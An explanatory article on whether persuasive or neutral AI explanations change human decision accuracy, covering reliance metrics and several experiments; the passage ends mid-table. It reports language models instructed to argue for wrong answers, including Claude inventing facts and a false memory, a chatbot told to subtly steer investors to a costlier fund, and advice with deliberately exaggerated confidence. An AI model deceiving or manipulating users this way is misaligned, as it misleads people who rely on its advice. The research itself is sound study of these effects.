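# How persuasive and neutral AI advice affect the accuracy of human decisions

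## What is persuasive or neutral AI advice, and how are decisions scored?

AI advice is a recommendation that an AI system gives to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors get it from software that reads scans, lenders from credit models, and chatbot users when they ask whether an email looks like a scam. The advice is meant to help people judge better than they would alone, and perhaps better than the AI would alone. Whether it does depends on how good the AI is and how people respond to its advice, and the wording may affect their response. Older decision aids mostly showed a label, a percentage or some highlighted words. Wording became a pressing question with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they can explain their reasons in prose and make the explanation neutral or persuasive on request.

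A traveller might read a hotel review online and think a real guest wrote it, while an AI system labels it fake. The traveller then has to decide which judgement to keep. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, based an experiment on this task, using reviews from a public collection of 400 genuine ones and 400 that online workers had made up. The stakes are low and the task requires no training, but researchers can score every decision because they know whether each review is genuine.

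A study of this situation can vary whether the AI's answer appears, whether an explanation comes with it, and how that explanation is worded. Prediction alone gives only the answer, such as "fake". Neutral advice adds an explanation that isn't written to convince, for instance that the review is probably fake because it describes no room and repeats the hotel's full name. Persuasive advice gives the same answer with an explanation written to make the reader accept it, for instance that no real guest writes like this, the empty praise gives it away, and anyone who books because of it will regret it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes another design, which shows the AI's reasoning but withholds its recommendation, on the theory that people will then read the reasoning more carefully.

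Isolating the effect of persuasive wording requires comparing neutral and persuasive advice that give the same answers. Comparing people who get persuasive advice with people who work alone mixes the effect of the wording with the effects of having an answer and an explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave a language model identical descriptions of students and changed only the last instruction. One version asked for a pass-or-fail prediction and an explanation, and another asked for the explanation in "a persuasive style". The researchers then kept only the cases in which the model predicted the same outcome under every instruction.

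### What makes advice persuasive

Persuasion is an intentional, non-coercive attempt to change someone's belief or choice through language. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines it similarly, as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. "Non-coercive" means that the traveller is free to ignore the AI. Although a machine produces the text in these experiments, the persuasion is intentional because a researcher wrote the instruction to persuade.

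Researchers sort the features that make a message persuasive into content, structure and style. For the hotel review, content is which clues the explanation mentions or leaves out, structure is whether the verdict comes before or after the evidence, and style is the use of hedges, emphasis and colourful language. These features are hard to vary one at a time. Exaggeration, for example, is a common persuasive technique, and Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that their most forceful explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so their experiment did not vary persuasion alone.

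Advice can count as persuasive without changing anyone's mind. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argues that researchers should define kinds of message by features of the text, not by their effects on readers. If "persuasive" meant "whatever changed people's minds", no study could find that persuasive advice had failed to change them. Such advice may well fail. Hölbling and colleagues describe the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist or reinterpret the message.

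So far the AI has chosen its own answer and then argued for it. In directed persuasion, someone else tells the AI in advance which answer to argue for, whether it is right or wrong. The argument may look much the same to the traveller, but it no longer depends on the AI's best guess.

### Answering first, or seeing the advice first

Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish concurrent designs, in which people see the advice with the case from the start, from sequential designs, in which they answer alone, then see the advice and may revise their answer. Psychologists call the sequential design the judge-advisor system, a name from older research on how people use each other's advice. *From Evidence to Decision* calls concurrent designs AI-first and sequential designs human-first.

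*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a typical sequential procedure. Participants read a profile of a person, predicted one of two outcomes and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and had to pick out the features it had highlighted, which showed whether they had read it. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again. Marusich and colleagues used a concurrent procedure, in which participants saw the profile and the AI's prediction together and answered once. Any explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot.

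If a study records only a traveller's final answer of "fake", it cannot show whether the traveller followed the AI or already thought so. Several of the measures below therefore also need the traveller's answer from before the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people relied on AI at the right moments. Of these, 20 used a procedure with two or more steps and four used a concurrent one; some used both. The review selected papers for having such measures, so the sequential design is probably less dominant in the field as a whole.

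Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice can itself change what they decide. *Thinking Twice* (2026) compared designs with and without this first answer and found such a difference. Steyvers and Kumar suggest that answering alone first makes people reflect and recall information they would otherwise have missed, though they also cite studies in which the order made no difference to overall performance. The design may also be unrealistic, since most chatbots do not ask for the user's answer before giving their own. Other designs show the advice only on request or after a delay, such as 30 seconds.

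### Scoring a hundred decisions

Suppose the traveller judges 100 reviews in a sequential study. Alone, the traveller is right on 60. The AI is right on 80, and its mistakes only partly overlap with the traveller's.

| First answer | AI's answer | Reviews | What the traveller does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps all 50 answers | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches on 18, keeps 12 | 18 |
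| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps 7, switches on 3 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps all 10 answers | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 75 |

Assisted accuracy, the share of right answers after the advice, is 75%. The traveller corrected 18 errors and made three new ones, a net gain of 15 points. The AI alone scores 80%, so this traveller would have done better to copy it every time. Researchers call it complementarity when assisted accuracy exceeds both the person's accuracy alone and the AI's. Complementarity was possible here, because a traveller who always knew whether to believe their own answer or the AI's would have reached 90%, missing only the ten reviews that both got wrong.

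Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that describe how well someone makes that choice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right (18 of 30 cases, or 60%). Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person kept their own answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong (7 of 10 cases, or 70%). Higher is better on both. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on RAIR and zero on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) also scored doctors' decisions this way in their dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

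As long as people stick to answers that the AI confirms, the two rates fix the number of right answers:

right answers = 50 + (RAIR × 30) + (RSR × 10) = 50 + 18 + 7 = 75

If a more forceful explanation raised RAIR to 80% and lowered RSR to 10%, the traveller would correct 24 errors, make nine new ones, and again end at 75% accuracy. A study that reported only accuracy would show no effect from the wording, even though the traveller would now give up nine out of ten correct answers that the AI contradicts.

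Both rates leave out the 60 reviews on which the traveller and the AI agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because an answer that matches the advice throughout does not show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that talks someone out of a correct answer and one that repeats a mistake the person would have made anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes the same cases. The small denominators make the rates sensitive to single answers. RSR in this example is based on ten reviews, so one more kept answer would raise it by ten percentage points.

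Reliance, which some papers call the agreement fraction, is a blunter measure. It is the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Reliance describes what people do, whereas trust is an attitude, so a customer can distrust a bank adviser but still take the advice. The traveller's final answer matches the AI's on 81 reviews: the 50 that both got right, the 21 on which the traveller switched, and the ten that both got wrong. Reliance is therefore 81%, but on 60 of those reviews the traveller already agreed with the AI before seeing its advice.

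A careful reader and a careless one could both end up with the AI's answer on 81% of reviews. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates the probability that someone follows the AI from the person's ability to tell one case from another. Discernment, which partly measures that ability, is how much more often a person follows the AI when it is right than when it is wrong. The traveller ends up with the AI's answer on 68 of the 80 reviews it judged correctly (85%) and on 13 of the 20 it got wrong (65%), a discernment of 20 percentage points. Someone who followed the AI on 81% of reviews picked at random, and took the opposite answer on the rest, would have a discernment of zero and would be right on only about 69 reviews.

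Discernment can be calculated without a first answer, so concurrent studies can report it. But it is still affected by overlap between the person's own answers and the AI's. Before seeing advice, the traveller already agreed with the AI on 50 of its 80 right answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so this agreement alone gives a discernment of 12.5 points. We therefore learn about an explanation by comparing discernment between groups that saw different advice on comparable cases.

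Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers agree on the idea and disagree on the denominator. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, divide by all the cases in which the AI was wrong (for overreliance) or right (for underreliance). Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which exactly one of the two, person or AI, started out right. Raees and Papangelis list formulas that divide by every initial disagreement. For the traveller's hundred reviews the results look like this:

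| What the rate divides by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice (Roemer and colleagues) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Cases where only the person, or only the AI, was first right (following Schemmer and colleagues) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| All initial disagreements (Raees and Papangelis) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The traveller's main fault is believing the AI too readily according to the first row, but not believing it enough according to the other two. The first row is closest to the ordinary meaning of the words and works for both study designs. However, comparing overreliance figures from different papers tells the reader little unless they know which denominator each paper used.

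All these calculations assume two possible answers, one of them correct. With five possible diagnoses, a doctor can switch from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer suggested by the AI, which raises reliance but does not change RAIR or RSR. Many requests to language models also have no single right answer, and Raees and Papangelis say existing measures do not yet cover such cases.

### Scoring confidence

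Many studies also ask people how confident they feel in each decision, because confidence doesn't always match accuracy. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Roemer and colleagues summarise it with the over-under index, which is mean confidence minus mean accuracy, both measured from 0 to 1. The index runs from −1 (complete underconfidence) through 0 (a perfect match) to +1 (complete overconfidence). If the traveller feels 70% sure on average when working alone and is right 60% of the time, the index is +0.10. If the advice then raises confidence to 90% and accuracy to 75%, the traveller is more accurate but also more overconfident, with an index of +0.15.

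The over-under index compares averages, so it doesn't show whether people are more confident when they are right. A traveller who got 75% of the final answers right and reported 75% confidence in every one would score zero, but those reports wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. Marusich and colleagues test whether accuracy rises with stated confidence, and call this property "calibration". Someone who is most confident on the easiest reviews but overconfident on all of them can do well on this test and badly on the over-under index. The index also needs confidence as a probability, so a researcher who collects ratings on a seven-point scale has to assume how a rating such as 6 converts to one.

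## Does persuasive wording change how often people are right?

Persuasive wording probably has little effect on how often people are right. In an experiment that tested this directly, Marusich and colleagues compared neutral and persuasive explanations of the same AI predictions and found no detectable difference in accuracy. People followed the AI somewhat more often when its prediction came with an explanation, but at least as much of the increase seems to have come from wrong predictions as from right ones. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of a few percentage points, and persuasion could still help people who ignore a good adviser.

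### One prediction, presented in four ways

The researchers recruited 320 adults through Prolific, a website that connects studies with paid participants. Half predicted whether students would pass or fail a secondary-school course, using 12 facts about each student, such as study time and absences. The other half predicted whether people in a US census earned more than $108,000 a year (the researchers adjusted the original 1994 cut-off of $50,000 for inflation). Both sets of records describe real people whose outcomes are known, so each prediction could be marked right or wrong.

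The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in March 2025 to generate the predictions and explanations. Its predictions were right for 67% to 69% of the student cases and 72% to 76% of the census cases, depending on the prompt. Each participant saw only one kind of advice, either the prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The paper calls the two persuasive versions "low" and "extreme" persuasion. The two datasets and four kinds of advice made eight groups of 40 people.

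The prompts for the different kinds of explanation differed only in their last instruction. The outputs below are all about a 17-year-old who had failed no classes, missed school twice and studied five to ten hours a week. GPT-4o predicted each time that the student would pass.

| Advice | Instruction for the explanation | From the resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "give an explanation why you have this prediction" | "these factors collectively suggest that the student is well-positioned to pass" |
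| Low persuasion | "using a persuasive style, give a brief explanation" | "This student is poised for success in their current class" |
| Extreme persuasion | "using a propaganda and logical fallacies style, give a brief explanation" | "any suggestion otherwise would be a baseless attack on this student's evident potential" |

All three texts use nearly the same facts but present them differently. The student had rated their family relationships as moderate. The neutral text describes them as unexceptional but no obvious hindrance, while the extreme text describes them as a stable support system. In another case, a manager worked 28 hours a week, which is a reason to doubt that she earned over $108,000. The neutral text notes that these are part-time hours but suggests that bonuses might make up for them. The extreme text presents the short week as a strategic choice and compares her college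 degree to a sword.

The neutral explanations were still one-sided. They listed reasons for the prediction and played down reasons against it, because the prompt asked GPT-4o to justify its answer rather than weigh both possibilities. The experiment compared plain and forceful arguments for the same answer, so it doesn't show what would happen if people read a balanced assessment.

The extreme condition is also a poor test of persuasiveness. The prompt asked for propaganda and logical fallacies, which someone trying to convince a sceptical reader would probably avoid. If people resist such a text, it could be because its tone is too persuasive or because its reasoning is bad. The low-persuasion condition is closer to what a company might produce if it asked a chatbot to be convincing. The three sets of texts did differ on automated measures of persuasive language. Their average length and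 reading difficulty were similar, so length and difficulty are unlikely to explain differences in people's decisions.

Participants practised on six cases and then judged 20 more, with each of the two possible answers correct in ten. If the prediction came with an explanation, the answer buttons appeared only after the explanation's last word. After choosing an answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and learned whether they had been right.

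### What the researchers predicted and what they found

Marusich and colleagues registered three hypotheses before the experiment, so they could not adjust their predictions to fit the data. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of advice had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

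| Measure | Registered hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About equal for prediction alone and neutral advice, lower with low persuasion, lowest with extreme persuasion | No significant difference (p = 0.44) |
| Reliance | Higher with stronger persuasion | Some difference between the four kinds of advice (p = 0.03), but only neutral advice was significantly above prediction alone (p = 0.03) |
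| Calibration | Confidence tracks accuracy best with prediction alone and neutral advice | No clear effect of the kind of advice |

The kind of advice accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's scores, while the dataset accounted for about 10%. Participants did better on the census cases, where GPT-4o was also right more often. The accuracy result contradicts the researchers' expectation that persuasion would make people less accurate. Persuasion also didn't produce the improvement that a designer who adds persuasive explanations to a product presumably hopes for.

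Reliance was highest with neutral and low-persuasion explanations and fell back towards the prediction-alone level with extreme ones. The difference between low persuasion and prediction alone was not quite statistically significant (p was just under 0.09). Marusich and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that participants may have found the extreme texts unconvincing, which would fit the theory that people resist a message once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them.

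This pattern suggests that including a written explanation raised reliance and that making it persuasive added nothing. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), 200 people saw predictions from conventional machine-learning models, and half of them also saw a short if-then rule explaining each prediction. The rules did not significantly raise reliance or accuracy. People may agree with advice more often when it is explained in fluent prose than by a bare rule, but the two experiments also differed in their AI systems, their participants and one of their datasets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

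People were right more often when they felt surer, to a similar degree with every kind of advice. They could still have been overconfident with all of them.

### Clues from the unplanned analyses

Relying more on an AI that is usually right would ordinarily produce more right answers. To find out why it hadn't, the researchers ran several analyses that they had not registered in advance. Another experiment would need to confirm these exploratory results, because analyzing data in enough different ways will turn up some patterns that are due to chance.

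The most important of these analyses separated the cases that GPT-4o got right from those it got wrong. In every group, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to spot errors. The gap was clearest among people who saw the prediction alone. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. Marusich and colleagues conclude that the explanations may have made people less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but they base this on averages and give no significance test for the pattern.

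Response times also differed (p = 0.03), mainly because people who read extreme explanations took much longer to answer. Timing began when the last word appeared, but the words appeared at an average of about 16 per second, several times faster than most people read, so the recorded times probably include some reading. People may have taken longer because they were weighing an argument they found suspicious, or because florid prose takes longer to read. Response times within the persuasive conditions varied widely from person to person.

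The researchers also counted how many participants were right more often than the AI advising them. The share was 30.0% with prediction alone, 31.2% with neutral explanations, 22.5% with low persuasion and 23.8% with extreme persuasion. These differences are not significant. Even when the groups are pooled, with 37 of 160 people in the two persuasive groups and 49 of 160 in the other two, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

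These shares are high compared with earlier experiments, probably because GPT-4o was easy to beat. In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, only 14 of the 200 people who received AI advice outscored the AI. Thirteen of them were predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task on which the AI was right only about 69% of the time. Ten of the 13 had seen only the AI's prediction, and three had also seen an explanation. These numbers are tiny, but as in the later result, people given less explanation were slightly more likely to outscore the AI.

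### What the experiment leaves open

Groups of 40 are too small to detect subtle effects when each person answers only 20 questions. Someone with a 70% chance of being right on each question will usually score between 50% and 90%, depending on luck. Averaging over the 80 people who saw each kind of advice removes most of this noise, but comparisons between two kinds of advice still have a margin of error of about three percentage points, or four to five within a single dataset. Differences in ability between participants widen these margins. A ten-point effect of wording is therefore very unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a two-point gain or loss, which would matter to a bank or hospital that makes thousands of decisions.

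The analysis of wrong predictions uses even less data. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so each participant saw only about six wrong predictions in 20 cases. The exact number varied because the researchers drew each person's cases at random from a pool of 46.

Participants got feedback after every decision, which is another reason for caution. They could learn within minutes that GPT-4o was wrong in roughly three cases in ten, and that a forceful explanation did not make a prediction more reliable. People rarely get such quick feedback outside a laboratory. A teacher who reads in September that a student will fail may not find out until summer whether the prediction was right, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Persuasive wording might have a larger effect on people who can't check the AI's accuracy as they work.

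The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether any of the advice made people more accurate than working alone. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that included such a group and used the same two datasets plus a third. Seeing a prediction clearly raised accuracy. But the AI was right on 88% of the census cases and 82% of the student cases, well above GPT-4o's rates, and just two of the 150 people who saw only its predictions outscored it.

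A less accurate AI may give no such benefit. In the 2020 experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, people without AI correctly predicted reoffending 63.7% of the time. Seeing predictions from an AI that was right about 69% of the time did not change that significantly, with or without an explanation. On census cases, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, both kinds of advice helped. GPT-4o's accuracy in the 2026 experiment was closer to 69% than to 84%. All four groups in that experiment may therefore have done about as well as they would have without advice, leaving little benefit for the wording to increase or reduce.

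Marusich and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. When they gave the same prompts to the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, automated measures of tone and persuasiveness showed broadly similar differences between the neutral and persuasive texts. They therefore expect similar results from people, though they did not test this. Their participants also read a single fixed text for each case, and a chatbot that can answer objections might be more persuasive.

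The type of task may matter as well. In the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), how often people followed right predictions and corrected wrong ones varied with the task and the kind of support they received. On RAVEN, which uses visual pattern puzzles, seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation only made them more confident. These studies tested the effect of adding an explanation, not of making it persuasive. Explanations might help more on problems where a reader can check the argument step by step. A reader cannot check whether a particular student passed, because the facts in the student's profile do not settle it.

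*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-written explanations did not improve accuracy in experiments where language models acted as the judges. The finding is therefore not evidence about human decisions and adds no support to the null result.

### How reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same

In a task with two possible answers, a person who receives AI advice is right if they follow the AI when it is right or reject it when it is wrong, since rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. The person's accuracy therefore depends only on the AI's own accuracy (a), the rate at which the person follows it when it is right (r_right), and the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong (r_wrong).

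accuracy = a × r_right + (1 − a) × (1 − r_wrong)

We can check the formula against the earlier hotel-review example. The AI was right on 80% of reviews, and the traveller ended up with its answer on 85% of those and 65% of the rest. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75, which matches the 75% we got by counting the reviews one by one.

Now suppose that an AI is right 70% of the time, and that a more persuasive explanation raises r_right from 85% to 90% and r_wrong from 65% to 77%. These figures are invented, but they resemble the pattern that Marusich and colleagues describe. Over 1,000 decisions they work out as follows:

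| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when it is right (700 cases) | 595 | 630 |
| Follows the AI when it is wrong (300 cases) | 195 | 231 |
| Reliance | 790 (79%) | 861 (86%) |
| Rejects the AI when it is wrong | 105 | 69 |
| Right decisions | 595 + 105 = 700 (70%) | 630 + 69 = 699 (70%) |

The person follows the AI on 71 more cases, accepting 35 more right predictions and 36 more wrong ones, so their accuracy barely changes. Their discernment falls from 20 percentage points to 13. Someone who looked only at reliance might conclude that the explanation had worked.

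Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show that people who rely on an AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, the person could be right in 40% to 100% of cases. They reach 100% if they follow only the AI's correct predictions, and 40% if every prediction they reject is correct.

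Conversely, accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement. Someone who can't tell right predictions from wrong ones at all will follow both at the same rate. If the AI is right 70% of the time, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that this person would be right 58% of the time when following 70% of its advice. Following all of it would make them right 70% of the time. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy by 12 percentage points just by getting people to follow the advice more often. Such a person can never do better than the AI, however, because that requires rejecting more wrong predictions than right ones.

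The 2026 experiment's combination of higher reliance and no detected change in accuracy doesn't prove that explanations harmed discernment. If wording raises r_right and r_wrong by the same amount, accuracy changes by (2a − 1) times that amount. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, seven extra points of reliance would add only 2.8 points of accuracy, which an experiment of that size could easily miss. The case for harm depends on the exploratory comparison of right and wrong predictions.

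### When persuasion would pay

Persuasive wording raises accuracy when the right answers it adds outnumber the wrong ones. In terms of the formula, the condition is:

a × (rise in r_right) > (1 − a) × (rise in r_wrong)

For an AI that is right 70% of the time, persuasive wording improves people's accuracy only if r_wrong rises by less than about 2.33 times as much as r_right. The invented explanation narrowly exceeded this limit, because r_wrong rose by 12 points and r_right by five, a ratio of 2.4. The limit depends on the AI's error rate, so the same wording can raise accuracy with one system and lower it with another.

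Persuasive wording can most easily raise accuracy when people underuse a good adviser. Imagine an AI that is right 90% of the time, and a sceptical user who follows 70% of its right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. Over 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the user is right 680 times. Suppose a persuasive explanation raises the two rates to 90% and 85%. The user accepts 180 more right predictions and 35 more wrong ones, and is right 825 times. Accuracy rises by 14.5 points, even though discernment, the gap between the two rates, falls from 20 points to five. A designer could reasonably argue that a neutral explanation would have left this user worse off.

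Both laypeople and dermatologists have failed to use good advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether exaggerating the advice could correct this. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income. They marked their answer and their confidence in it on a single sliding scale, then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could revise their response. In the first round of data, the advice was right about 80% of the time, but participants changed their answers only about half the time, and their final answers were right in 74% to 77% of cases.

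The researchers used these responses to build a statistical model of how people react to advice, which they used to choose how much to exaggerate the advice's confidence. The altered advice recommended the same answers but displayed more confidence than the evidence justified. New participants were randomly assigned to the honest or the exaggerated version, and the exaggerated one mostly made them more accurate. In a follow-up with British participants, the exaggerated version raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. The improvement was statistically significant for the American and British participants combined (p = 0.009).

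In the American experiment, the gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time. We would expect this from the break-even condition, since a push towards the adviser's answer helps more when that answer is usually right. But the experiment varied the displayed confidence level, not the wording of an explanation, and the "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

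In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), overconfident AI led people to accept wrong advice more often and made their decisions worse. Underconfident AI also made decisions worse, because people rejected advice they should have taken. These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Vodrahalli and colleagues. Exaggerated confidence can help people who are too sceptical of a reliable adviser but mislead those who already trust an adviser enough or too much. Designers therefore need to know which group their users belong to before they can tell whether persuasion will help them.

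Persuasive wording also can't correct every cause of wrong decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* compares people's decisions with the best achievable by combining their own information with the AI's. It separates losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. Wording that makes people more compliant can reduce the loss from following a good AI too rarely, but it doesn't help them spot the AI's errors. The sceptical user who went from 680 right decisions to 825 would have reached 900 by copying the AI every time. An explanation that was forceful only when the AI had strong evidence could do better, because it would raise r_right more than r_wrong. The prompts in the 2026 experiment set the same degree of persuasion for every case, however strong the evidence was.

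The break-even condition also gives all errors equal weight, although some often do more harm than others. With the persuasive explanation, the sceptical user accepted 180 more right predictions and 35 more wrong ones, a ratio of about five to one. If accepting a wrong prediction did more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the persuasive explanation would increase the total harm, even though it raised accuracy from 68% to 82.5%.

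## What happens when the AI is told which answer to argue for?

People become more accurate when an AI argues for the right answer and less accurate when it argues for the wrong one. In two experiments, compared with no advice, arguing for the right answer raised accuracy by 8 to 26 percentage points, and arguing for the wrong answer lowered it by 15 to 29 points.

These effects are far larger than any that Marusich and colleagues could have missed when they varied the wording around GPT-4o's own predictions. But the experiments measure different things. In directed persuasion, the experimenter decides how often the advice is right, often by a random draw, so the AI's accuracy (a in the formula above) reflects the study's design and not the AI's ability. The AI also has to defend its assigned answer even when the case for it is weak. The prompt in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When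 They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, forbids the chatbot to change its answer and allows it to lie.

Telling the AI which answer to argue for produces plenty of wrong advice, so researchers can measure the help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice separately. But the average effect across both mostly reflects how much wrong advice the experimenter chose to include.

### A quiz with a partner who may be lying

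In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 tried to influence the answers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions. Some tested general knowledge, some offered one real and one invented answer, and some asked for a forecast two weeks ahead.

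For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders each earned a £10 bonus on top of a £5 fee.

One question was whether Darwin made his scientific voyage on the Beagle, which he did. Claude was assigned to argue that he didn't, and replied that Darwin's ship was the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's. It added that it remembered this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same assignment said that Darwin sailed on the Terrier, and that the builder had named it after his favourite breed of dog.

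| Who the quiz taker talked to | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |

Nobody knew the answers to the forecasting questions at the time, so persuaders argued for or against the outcome that recent trends suggested. Claude's effects were larger when those questions were excluded, at about +14 and −19 points.

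Claude and the human persuaders both had to argue for answers drawn in the same random way, so comparing them isolates persuasive skill better than comparing Claude's partners with people who worked alone. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer on 88.6% of questions when it argued for the right one and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude's lead over humans was therefore larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5 points). Discernment, the gap between the two rates, was about 43 points with Claude and 50 with humans. Since about half the advice was wrong, Claude's partners averaged roughly 69% accuracy, slightly less than people who worked alone.

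Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. Claude also used more absolute words, such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of these words won more agreement. That is only a correlation. DeepSeek v3, which the researchers tested in a follow-up, used such words even more often but persuaded people less than Claude.

The follow-up had 559 participants and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

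### The AI's influence faded during the quiz

On the first question, quiz takers were about 13 points more likely to go along with Claude than with a human persuader. This gap shrank by about one point per question, to around four points by the tenth. DeepSeek's influence fell at a similar rate, while the human persuaders' influence stayed the same.

Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Agreement with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question in those cases, but by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points when it argued for the right answer. Quiz takers did not learn the correct answers until the end, so they must have been reacting to the conversations. Liu and colleagues also looked at episodes in which Claude argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one. Agreement with Claude was 72.6% before such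 an episode and 60.5% afterwards. Well-informed people have these episodes sooner and are harder to mislead anyway, which could explain some of the drop. But the same analysis found almost no drop for human persuaders, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

People may have become warier because they recognised that they were talking to an AI. About nine in ten of Claude's partners correctly identified it as an AI when asked at the end. However, half of the people with a human partner also thought they were talking to an AI, and they did not become more resistant to wrong answers. The way the models argued may have revealed that they were AIs, perhaps through repetition, since both models reused the same rhetorical devices more than humans did.

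Participants answered ten questions in half an hour, and about half the advice was wrong, which gave them an unusually good opportunity to notice when an adviser was misleading them. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about a pension doesn't get that practice.

### Two index funds, one of them always better

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested a single financial decision. Participants first chose how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

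Because both funds grow at the same rate, the better choice depends only on the fees and the size of the payments. With a payment of x, the investor keeps a sum proportional to

(x − fee per payment) × (1 − percentage fee)

Someone who invests 45 units per period gets 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 from A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 from B, before growth, so A is better. Above 66.7 units B is better, and someone who invests 100 gets 89.2 from A and 91.2 from B. The better fund doesn't depend on how the index performs, so the researchers could mark each choice as right or wrong without knowing how much risk the investor would tolerate.

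The adviser was a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers randomly chose which provider it would promote and instructed it in its prompt to subtly steer undecided investors toward that provider. When they instead asked the model which provider was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases. Bad advice in the experiment was therefore almost entirely due to the instruction, not to an inability to work out the fees.

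The main comparison covered 2,100 investors, of whom 300 got no advice and 600 got advice from each of three kinds of adviser. The lay advisers were other participants, who earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they had to promote.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
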